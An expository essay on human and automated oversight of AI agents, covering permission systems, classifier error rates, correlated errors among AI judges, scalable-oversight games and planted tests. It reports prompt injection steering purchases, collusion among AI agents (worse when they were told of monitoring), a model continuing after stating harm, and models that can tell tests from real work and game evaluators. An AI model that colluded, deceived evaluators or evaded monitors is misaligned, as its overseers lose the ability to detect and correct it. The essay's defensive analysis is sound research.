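Attackers who planted instructions in AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time when there was no defence. Progent reduced this to 1.0%, and it reduced the rate on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. In AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the first list of permissions was never changed, and zero when a careful person reviewed that list and every expansion.

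These results concern attackers who try to make an agent do something unrelated to its task, such as forwarding a mailbox to a stranger, which a rule can easily exclude. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the task requires, such as one that steers the agent towards a particular product among several valid ones. The planted sentence about a five-year warranty is an attack of this kind. A rule about a single call also can't track the total budget. Progent doesn't cover what the agent writes to its user either, such as a false claim that the desks are the cheapest available.

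*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment, adds that the guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete, and that planted text may lead the update step to relax them. The solver addresses this second risk as long as someone actually reviews the expansions, but it doesn't ensure that the rules are correct and complete. If the user's request is vague, the model may draft a list that allows too much, and Progent will enforce that list as written.

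AgentSpec shows that rules written by a model can also be too narrow or too broad. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. Rules written by people caught more than 90% of risky programs, and rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87%. Some of o1's rules were so narrow that they recognized only the sensitive files named in its examples. One overly broad rule, meant to stop a household robot from pouring dangerously, banned all pouring, including watering a plant. The handwritten rules stopped all the robot's hazardous tasks, but they also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

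### A thousand actions, five of them dangerous

Because dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can block many acceptable actions. If a share p of N actions is dangerous, and a checker has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, it stops Np(1 − m) dangerous actions and wrongly blocks N(1 − p)f acceptable ones. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous.

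| Checker | Dangerous actions stopped (of 5) | False alarms (of 995) |
|---|---|---|
| Person, average in the planted-command experiment | 0.7 | at most 29 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 0.25 | at most 30 |
| Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic's first figures | 4.2 | 4 |
| The same classifier, vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 1.5 | 317 |
| A later version, scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 4.6 | 20 |
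| Fixed rules (assumed rates) | 3 | 10 |

The experiment gave no false-alarm rate for people, so the figures for people assume they refuse 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code's users do. The row for fixed rules is invented for illustration. It assumes the rules cover three of the five dangers and their author forgot to allow 1% of legitimate actions. Real rules would stop all five dangers if each involved an unlisted supplier, and none if each looked like a normal order.

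Based on Anthropic's figures, about half of the classifier's eight blocks are correct, so a person could reasonably look into each one. When requests are vague, the classifier blocks 29.7% of the dangerous actions and 31.9% of the acceptable ones. A block is then no evidence that an action is dangerous, and looking into all 318 would waste time. Yang and colleagues likewise found no statistically significant difference between how often the three products blocked authorized and out-of-scope actions.

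False alarms can also bring back approval fatigue. At 318 blocks per thousand actions, a session would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks after about 60 actions, and the user would be clicking through prompts again. At eight blocks per thousand, reaching the limit would take about 2,500 actions.

All dangerous actions are weighted equally in the table. Stopping four out of five is a terrible result if the fifth empties the company's account, though a good one if it only places a wrong order. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

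### Approving plans and approving single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users also see the plan while changing course is still easy, and they review one plan rather than what might be hundreds of commands.

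Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, but they have no reason to object to most single commands. The figures therefore don't show that people review plans thirteen times as carefully. Anthropic has not published a fair comparison, which would put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a single command and count how often people notice it in each.

There is still a good argument for having people review plans rather than commands. Yang and colleagues found that the most useful missing information was the scope, which the user usually knows and the checker doesn't, and a plan is a natural place to state it. If the office manager reads "order twelve desks from the cheapest approved supplier" and adds "no extras, and no more than $400 each", the ordering system can enforce the price limit, and a model checking the order has grounds to block the warranty. When the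 three agents in the study repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

A plan can't replace later checks, because agents change their plans as they work. Progent suggests asking again when the agent needs more authority than it already has. Vorwerck's interviews suggest also looking closely at the few actions that affect somebody else or can't be undone. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro lets the classifier handle all his coding but personally reads every code review that goes out to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publication, so they may not be typical, but their habits make sense.

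In the purchasing example, the office manager would approve the agent's plan and its limits, then get a prompt only when the agent tries to exceed a limit or make a large payment. The manager might get three prompts instead of forty. Even fresh testers did badly, so it is unclear whether people would read those three carefully. That probably depends on what the prompt shows, since "Pay $3,480 for twelve desks and a warranty you didn't ask for" is much easier to judge than a tool call with nine fields.

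### What reviewers need, and whether they keep their skill

A reviewer can also approve work that looks right but isn't. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

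Reviewing every step is rarely practical, however. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling about 7,200 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They argue that reviewers need a few signals chosen for the task. The laboratory's lead researcher used one to check another analysis, of how flies walk. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot could still look normal if an error had shifted every label by one video frame.

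Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can observe what it is doing and have real control over it. Many products offer a pause button but little help in deciding when to press it. A reviewer with so little help risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. For example, if a manager clicks through two hundred approvals a day and a bad order goes through, the company can point to the manager's approval, even though nobody could have read all two hundred.

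The fieldwork covers one laboratory and shows how oversight fails, but not how often. The proposed remedy divides the work between the agent's makers and the company. The makers would let a reviewer click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. The company would decide who may stop an agent or demand a rerun, and give that person the time and training to do it.

People's training in how to check an agent's work may not last if the agent does all the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that people acquire and keep the skill to judge work by doing it. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may gradually lose the ability to notice a missing clause. Better systems could therefore make oversight worse, because they leave people less practice and fewer errors to learn from.

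The article gives evidence for part of this. In flight simulators, professional pilots made errors in about 55% of the cases where an automated system had failed or misled them, even though they had the information to catch the problem. That shows people relying too much on automation, which can happen on the first day, but it doesn't show them losing skill over the years. The article has no measurements of skill loss among people who oversee agents. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment isn't evidence of skill loss either, since it happened within single sessions.

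The worry is still plausible. The biologist's plot was useful because he knew how a fly walks, and someone who had only approved an agent's results might not have thought to look at the legs. Pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot, and the article recommends similar practice for office work. The office manager could place one order in twenty by hand to stay familiar with normal prices and delivery terms. The company could also occasionally slip a bad order into the queue to see whether the manager still notices.

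## Whether every overseer needs another overseer

If the company slips bad orders into the manager's queue, someone has to write those orders and look at the results. That person may be careless or owe the manager a favour. The company could appoint an auditor to watch that person, but it would have the same doubts about the auditor.

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traced this worry to two ancient writers. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives, since the husbands could not trust the guards either. About five centuries earlier, Plato had presented the opposite view in the *Republic*. Socrates says there that the guardians of a city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thought the daily newspapers offered little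 evidence for Glaucon's view, but he didn't share Juvenal's despair.

### The regress argument

Juvenal's question leads to the oversight regress, which has four premises:

1. An agent is reliable only if a reliable overseer checks it.
2. Every overseer is itself an agent of this kind.
3. The number of overseers is finite.
4. No overseer checks itself, either directly or through a chain of others.

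It follows that no agent is reliable. If the purchasing agent were reliable, it would have a reliable overseer by premise 1, that overseer would have one too by premise 2, and so on. By premise 4, no overseer can appear twice in the chain, so each step needs a new one, and by premise 3 they run out. Anyone who thinks that some agents are reliable has to reject at least one premise.

Premise 2 is easy to believe when the overseer is a language model. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, calls using AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but potentially perilous. It warns that the monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a failure could do more damage because people would have come to rely on the monitoring.

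Premise 3 looks weaker for AI than it did for the husbands Juvenal wrote about. Hurwicz considered letting one guardian watch several others and concluded that the capacity for guarding might still run out. But a company can run a thousand copies of a checking model, which it could never do with managers.

A longer chain of overseers doesn't solve the problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes each overseer by the cases it can tell apart. A judge who reads only the final answer to a maths problem can't distinguish a sound solution from a flawed one that reaches the same number. Only a sharper judge could establish that this judge is good enough for the job, and the same question then arises about the sharper one. Even if the chain ends with the sharpest judge there is, nobody has certified that judge. So the company needs an overseer it can rely on for some reason other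 than another overseer's approval, and Hurwicz offers several such reasons.

### Physical devices

Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves through the wrong exit. Hurwicz also mentions peoples who punished wrongdoers by leaving them on an island without a boat. These devices are counterexamples to premise 2, because spikes enforce a rule but are not agents that could take a bribe.

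Hurwicz thought this was perhaps the least important of his replies. It is probably more important for AI agents because they act through software, which lets a company put a fixed barrier in front of most of what they do. The prepaid card with $200 on it and the gateway's spending limit are both such barriers.

Fixed checks can also be more accurate than models when the evidence is clear. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) constructed cases in which a 20-line program could identify leaked information perfectly. Nine AI monitors averaged 60.9% on the same cases, where guessing would give 50%. Xu also asked two leading models to review an earlier version of the benchmark. Both certified it as sound, but a simple statistical test then revealed a bias that invalidated three of Xu's findings.

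A device works only if someone can state the rule in terms the device can measure and there is no way around the device. Tyre spikes don't stop a thief who drives out through the proper exit, and a spending limit doesn't stop an agent from buying an unwanted warranty that fits the budget. Someone also has to install the device, and that person is an agent too, so the regress returns. It is weaker, though, because the company has to check the installation only when someone changes it, while it has to keep watching an overseer who exercises judgement. Checking is easier still if the device is simple enough for someone to verify completely.

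### Overseers who are honest by disposition

Hurwicz calls people "intervenors" if their own ethics rule out corruption and they have the standing or power to discourage it in others. They are counterexamples to premise 1, since they are reliable even though nobody checks them. Glaucon in effect assumed that all guardians are intervenors. Hurwicz thought that such people exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose judges from among them.

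The AI version is a model that has learned good values in training and so reports a bad order whether or not anyone is watching. This may well be achievable, but it is hard for the company to know whether the training has worked. In AISI's replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 could state that continuing would cause harm and then continue, so asking a model about its values is a poor test of how it will act.

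Watching the model's behaviour is better, but Mahran proves a limit on that too. A model that can distinguish at least everything its evaluator can is able to give exactly the answers the evaluator expects from a less capable model. Passing a test therefore shows that the model can draw the distinctions in the test, but not what else it can distinguish, which might include the difference between a test and real work.

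A human judge also remains the same person from one year to the next, while the model behind an automated checker can change. Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that in 50 of 112 batches, the provider of one checking model had served a different version from the one requested. In most of those batches, only a field recorded with each call showed the substitution. The company's trust in a checker can therefore become outdated, just as its trust in the agent can.

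Hurwicz's lecture is about guardians who break the rules on purpose, but an AI overseer with good values may still approve the wrong order because it misread the request or believed a forged invoice.

### Voters as the top level

Suppose the officials who enforce a safety law are corrupt and their supervisors are too. Hurwicz points out that if the supervisors are elected, citizens can vote them out, and have a reason to because the law protects citizens. This reply also rejects premise 1, but it only requires voters to look after themselves, not to be unusually honest.

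For AI overseers, the top level would be the people harmed by mistakes. If the office manager keeps finding warranties on the invoices, she can replace the model that approved them. This works when the people affected notice the harm, can trace it to the overseer and have the power to remove that overseer. They may never notice a leak of customer data, and a payment can empty the account before they can act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that people struggle to oversee agents acting at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency shutdown and rollback may not work.

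Elections also work partly through fear, because officials behave better after seeing their predecessors voted out. There is no good reason to assume that a model will be more careful because the company replaced its predecessor. The threat of replacement does affect the firm that sells the model, which would lose a customer, but only if the company can switch to another supplier. A similar test applies to outside institutions that answer to the public.

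### Officials who gain by exposing corruption

Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. Nobody had elected these officials, and Hurwicz doesn't assume they were especially virtuous. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Premise 1 fails again, this time because the officials had more to gain from exposing the corruption than from joining it.

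A developer can reward a checking model in training for each fault it finds, or a company can pay a vendor for each one. The reward has to be larger than what the overseer could gain by keeping quiet, and someone has to confirm that the faults are real. Otherwise the overseer gains by inventing them. If a second model confirms the faults, the company needs a reason to trust that model too. Planted tests avoid this problem because the company knows the right answers in advance, and a contract can tie the overseer's reward to its results on them.

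Hurwicz defines enforcement as successful when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. This depends on what everyone else is doing, as a person who normally obeys the law may gain little from obeying it if nobody else does. Hurwicz doesn't claim that self-interest always produces honest behaviour.

### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz's last arrangement has three guards. The first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Every guard has an overseer without a fourth guard, so premise 4 is false.

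Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must make the watched guard truthful. The circular arrangement does nothing to ensure this, and tends to preserve whatever state it starts in. If all three guards are honest, each has good reason to stay honest. But if they agree to share the treasure, each reports that all is well, and nobody outside the circle learns otherwise.

Collusion of this kind is a practical concern for AI systems. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) cites cases in which it appeared without anyone asking for it, including among trading agents and among agents that review each other's work, an arrangement very close to Hurwicz's circle. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that, in tests of AI agents making market decisions, telling the agents they were under observation reduced the severity of collusion only marginally.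 In one condition, telling an agent that its thoughts would be monitored led to more collusion.

Detecting collusion from models' internal states is also harder than early results suggested. The best detector in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* scored 1 at separating colluding agents from others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without the instruction to collude, it scored 0.61. It had mostly been detecting the instruction, which some agents receive but refuse to follow.

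The circle can still work if at least one guard would report the others and has someone outside the circle to report to. Its reliability then comes from the honest guard or the outsider, and the company could have relied on either without the circle.

### Reliability as a matter of degree

Most overseers are partly reliable, though the regress argument treats each one as either reliable or unreliable. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The usual way to reduce such a miss rate is defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as having several protections, so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail.

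If a second checker also misses 11%, independently of the first, both will miss the same dangerous action about 1.2% of the time (0.11 × 0.11). A third independent checker would reduce this to about 0.13%. If errors multiplied like this, the regress would be harmless, because each new overseer would remove most of the remaining risk and the company could stop adding them once the rest was small enough to accept.

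Errors multiply only if they are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When two checkers have the same miss rate p, the probability that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table shows the results for two checkers that each miss 11%.

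| Correlation between errors | Dangerous actions both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 45% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% |

If two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five times as many dangerous actions get past both as would if their errors were independent. A less accurate second checker can therefore be more useful if its errors are independent of the first's. One that misses 30% of dangerous actions brings the combined miss rate down to 3.3%.

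When there are three or more models, their individual error rates and the correlations between pairs do not determine how often they all fail together, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves. Suppose the company adds a third checker that also misses 11% of dangerous actions and has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two. The share of dangerous actions that all three miss could be anywhere from 1.2% to 6.1%. At 6.1%, the third checker catches nothing that the first two both missed. The company can find the actual rate only by testing the three together.

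Each layer of oversight also produces its own false alarms. If either of two checkers can block an order, and each blocks 2% of acceptable orders, together they will block up to 4%.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

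Better models don't solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A company that checks its agent with a closely related model should expect similar leniency.

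More recent models show correlations close to the 0.5 in the table. Among 15 models current in June 2026, Chen measured average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems. This figure rests on only 17 problems, but it is more than twice the share expected from the pairwise correlations.

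Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

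These studies mostly tested answers to questions, whereas a checker at a gateway judges actions, so Yang's measurements are closer to the purchasing company's situation. Yang ran a set of fixed rules and four AI judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, but combined with one of the judges they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

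Replacing a judge in the pair with the rules cut the number of missed dangerous actions by three quarters, even though the rules were less accurate than that judge. The rules match patterns in an action's text, while a judge assesses its meaning, so they tend to make different mistakes. This advantage depends on the rules fitting the work, and they missed 52.9% on a set of actions from fields they were not written for. Yang's tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

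Buying the second checker from another company is a weaker form of diversity. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and read their verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest happened by chance, and only more accurate models can reduce that part.

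### Weaker systems that oversee stronger ones

The checkers so far all examined the same action, so a bad action got through only if every checker missed it. In another kind of chain, each overseer checks whether the next can be trusted, so the whole chain fails if any one of them fails. For example, people check a modest AI system until they trust it, then that system checks a stronger one, which checks a stronger one still.

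Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such chains would succeed. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. From the results they gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

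p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, as measured by a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. They could then estimate how a Guard would do against a Houdini of any given strength. For a chain, they multiplied the Guard's chances at each step and looked for the best number of steps.

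| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

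Debate looks much better than the other games, partly because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others.

Whether extra steps help depends on how much the game favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and the company wants to oversee a system 400 points above its trusted one. In a single step the two advantages cancel, and the chance of success is 50%. With an intermediate system halfway between the two, the Guard wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%, because each step is more likely to succeed but more steps have to. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

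The estimates rest on generous assumptions and are not forecasts for current systems. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results for chains from them, treating the steps as independent. They also assumed that once a Guard has won, the system it oversaw becomes a trustworthy Guard for the next step. Catching a model's backdoor shows that the overseer can detect that trick, but someone still has to make the model trustworthy. The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the best.

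The more lasting result is that the probabilities of success multiply. Even if a chain succeeds 90% of the time, a developer who has to repeat the process for each new generation of models has less than an even chance of getting through seven generations without a failure. A failure may also go unnoticed because, as Mahran points out, a pass from an overseer too coarse for the task looks the same as a pass from an adequate one.

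### What a finite chain needs

A finite chain of overseers is worth having if its last check is better than its first. For routine purchases, the last check could be a tested, fixed spending limit, so that the company's worst loss doesn't depend on any overseer's judgement. For decisions that no rule can settle, such as whether the office needs the warranty, the last check has to be a person who would bear the cost and can stop the payment in time. If that person sees only the top model's summary, the decision still depends on the model's judgement.

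An overseer in the middle of the chain should see something the others don't. Mahran proves that an added monitor makes the group more discerning only if it can tell apart two cases that no existing member can. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies a similar idea to payments. If three models all read the same forged invoice, one forgery can fool all three, so Zanolini counts how many independent sources support a payment rather than how many models approve it. Zanolini also recommends adding a rule engine, since persuasive text has no effect on it.

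The company also needs to know how often its overseers fail together, which their separate scores won't show. It can estimate part of this without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models about a claim and, in a separate query, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. For example, the company could ask its two checkers whether an order stays within the office manager's request and, separately, whether it goes beyond it. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what pairs of models jointly accepted was false, and this method could prove only 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both models are consistently wrong. To find those, the company needs to test its checkers on orders whose right answer it already knows.

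## Testing an overseer with cases whose answer is known

A planted test is a case with a known right answer, hidden among real cases to measure a checker's performance. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows that such tests can also give a checker a reason to do the work, so they are one answer to the oversight regress.

### The restaurant till

Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and tell her whether the money matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he can report one without counting. A bonus for clean reports has the same problem. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but it also gives him no reason to count. Economists had suggested flat wages as a way to get honest reports, but Rahman points out that this doesn't work if checking takes any effort.

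In Rahman's solution, Ann takes money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. She pays him on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Ann can check the accountant without a second accountant, because she knows what an honest count would find on the nights when she took the money. The chain of overseers can therefore end with her.

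### Robinson, Friday and the secret instruction

Rahman's formal model has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working and monitoring each take one unit of effort. Robinson learns what Friday did only if he monitors. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report "he worked" every day without looking, and Friday, knowing this, would stop working.

The owner therefore secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Robinson earns 1/μ if he reports work when Friday was told to work, and 1/(1 − μ) if he reports shirking when Friday was told to shirk. He earns nothing if his report doesn't match the instruction.

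With μ = 0.9, the two payments are 1.11 and 10. In the table, the effort Robinson saves by resting counts as a gain of 1.

| What Robinson does | Effort saved | Average payment | Total | Total if both payments rise by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports what he sees | 0 | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Rests and always reports work | 1 | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 | 2.1 |

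At the original payments, Robinson does equally well by checking and by guessing, so he is willing to check but has no reason to prefer it. If the owner multiplies both payments by k, checking yields 2k and guessing yields 1 + k, so checking is strictly better whenever k is even slightly above 1.

The payment for spotting shirking is nine times as large because Friday shirks a ninth as often as he works, so Robinson can't profit by always giving the more common answer. If Robinson checks with a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, his average payment is (1 − f) + (1 − m), or 2 − m − f, whatever the value of μ. By this measure, Claude Code's classifier would have earned 0.98 on the vague requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, slightly less than the 1 that Robinson earns by giving the same answer every day.

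The scheme also works when there are real thefts. Suppose Ann pays Bob on Robinson's terms, and a waiter steals on a share t of the nights when she takes nothing. Bob collects an average of 1 per night from Ann's planted thefts if he always reports the mismatches he finds, and t from the waiter's thefts if he always hides them. Reporting therefore pays better unless the waiter steals every night, although Bob loses his wage on the nights when he reports a real theft.

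### Where the contract breaks down

Rarer tests require larger payments. If the owner tells Friday to shirk one day in a hundred, the payment for spotting it is 100, and at one day in a thousand it is 1,000. An owner who can pay at most 20 must test on at least one day in twenty. Each test also loses a day of Friday's work. Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid this loss by asking Friday to do something that doesn't interrupt his work, such as changing the colour of his socks. This would show that Robinson had looked, but not that he could tell good work from bad.

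The instruction also has to stay secret. If Friday tells Robinson the instruction, both can rest and still collect their pay. Hurwicz's three guards have the same weakness. Rahman finds payments that make Friday no better off for telling Robinson the truth, but Robinson can still buy the information from him.

The owner might cheat too. Ann could keep Bob's wage by falsely claiming that she took money one night. Rahman deals with this by adding a second worker and having Robinson pay the workers when he reports wrongly, so that the payments add up to zero. The owner then gains nothing by lying, so nobody needs to watch her. The purchasing company can apply the same principle. Whoever writes the bad orders should not run the checker or gain from its result, and should record the right answers before the checker sees the orders.

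Robinson might also find a shortcut that no test exposes. Rahman argues that this would be harmless, because a shortcut that produces the same reports as real monitoring, whatever Friday does, catches his shirking just as often. This part of the argument is the hardest to transfer to AI. It assumes that the owner can plant every kind of failure that matters, which is feasible when Friday can do only two things. A company whose agent reads strangers' web pages can't list every way an order might go wrong.

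### Covert tests of people

Airport screeners are in Bob's position, because only they know whether they are scrutinizing a suitcase or daydreaming. According to Rahman, the US Transportation Security Administration tests them covertly by superimposing images of bombs on their screens or by trying to smuggle weapons through the checkpoint. The false images are safe but test only the person at the screen. Smuggling a weapon also tests how staff respond when they find it, but if they miss it, a real weapon gets past them.

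In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, set up a special investigations unit. Among other things, the unit tried to smuggle nuclear materials across the border and to obtain Medicare billing numbers without proper documents. Clients on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks such as judging image quality, mix in images whose quality they already know.

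Police forces have used both random and targeted tests. Internal investigators in Oakland and New York dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand in the full amount. They also left money in illegally parked cars to test tow-truck drivers already suspected of stealing. Investigators can use random tests to estimate how common dishonesty is across a force, and targeted tests to look for evidence against particular people. Rahman gives no success rates for any of these programmes, so they are evidence that organizations find such tests practical, but not that the tests work.

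### What carries over to an AI checker

People can use planted tests to measure an AI checker and act on the results, although the tests can't motivate it the way Ann's deal motivates Bob, since it earns no wage or bonus. The purchasing company might let a checker approve orders of up to $1,000 alone while its miss rate stays below 2%, send more orders to the manager if the rate rises above that, and retrain or replace the checker if it passes 5%. The company should choose these thresholds before it sees the results, when nobody has a reason to excuse a bad score.

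Rahman's payments have a close counterpart in training, where a developer rewards a model for correct answers. If only 0.5% of the training orders are bad and every correct answer earns the same reward, a model that approves everything is right 99.5% of the time. Weighting the rewards by 1/μ and 1/(1 − μ) removes the advantage of approving everything.

Incentives help only when a checker can do the job but doesn't put in the effort. That may have been true of the workers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, but a model that was never given the user's real limits will miss violations no matter how its developer rewards it. A planted test records the same miss in both cases, so someone has to read the failures to find out whether the checker needs better incentives or the missing information.

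### Reading the results

Suppose the company plants 300 bad orders and the checker stops them all. If the checker's miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. A checker with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore stop all 300 less than one time in twenty, which is what it means to put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. After n cases with no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, so lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses.

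| Misses in 300 planted cases | Measured miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

A checker that misses one case in 300 may be no worse than one that misses none, since the bounds on their miss rates are so close. Replacing a checker over that one miss would be a mistake, unless the miss revealed a weakness that an attacker could use again.

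The calculation also treats the 300 cases as independent. If someone wrote ten bad orders and produced thirty versions of each by changing the supplier and the price, the checker may get all thirty versions of an order right or all thirty wrong. In the worst case, the company has effectively run ten tests, and ten clean results show only that the miss rate is below 26%.

The bound's main limitation is that it covers only cases like the planted ones. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), Griffin, Makins and colleagues found that the measured miss rate of a monitor once used at OpenAI ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending on how the test cases were made. That range is far wider than any in the table, and planting more cases of the same kind would not narrow it.

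A checker's known miss rate can be used to correct its count of real cases. If a checker misses 10% of planted bad orders and stops 45 real ones in a year, there were probably about 50 real ones in all. AISI used examples that staff had identified by hand to test a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

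### Which cases to plant, how often, and at what risk

A company can start with past incidents, then add orders that break each written limit by a small amount. An order for $5,050 under a $5,000 limit is a better test than one for $50,000. To measure false alarms, the company should also plant acceptable orders that look strange, such as forty keyboards for an office that is about to open. Each case needs a right answer that nobody disputes. If finance and the office manager disagree about whether a five-year warranty was within the request, the case only shows whose view the checker's answer matches.

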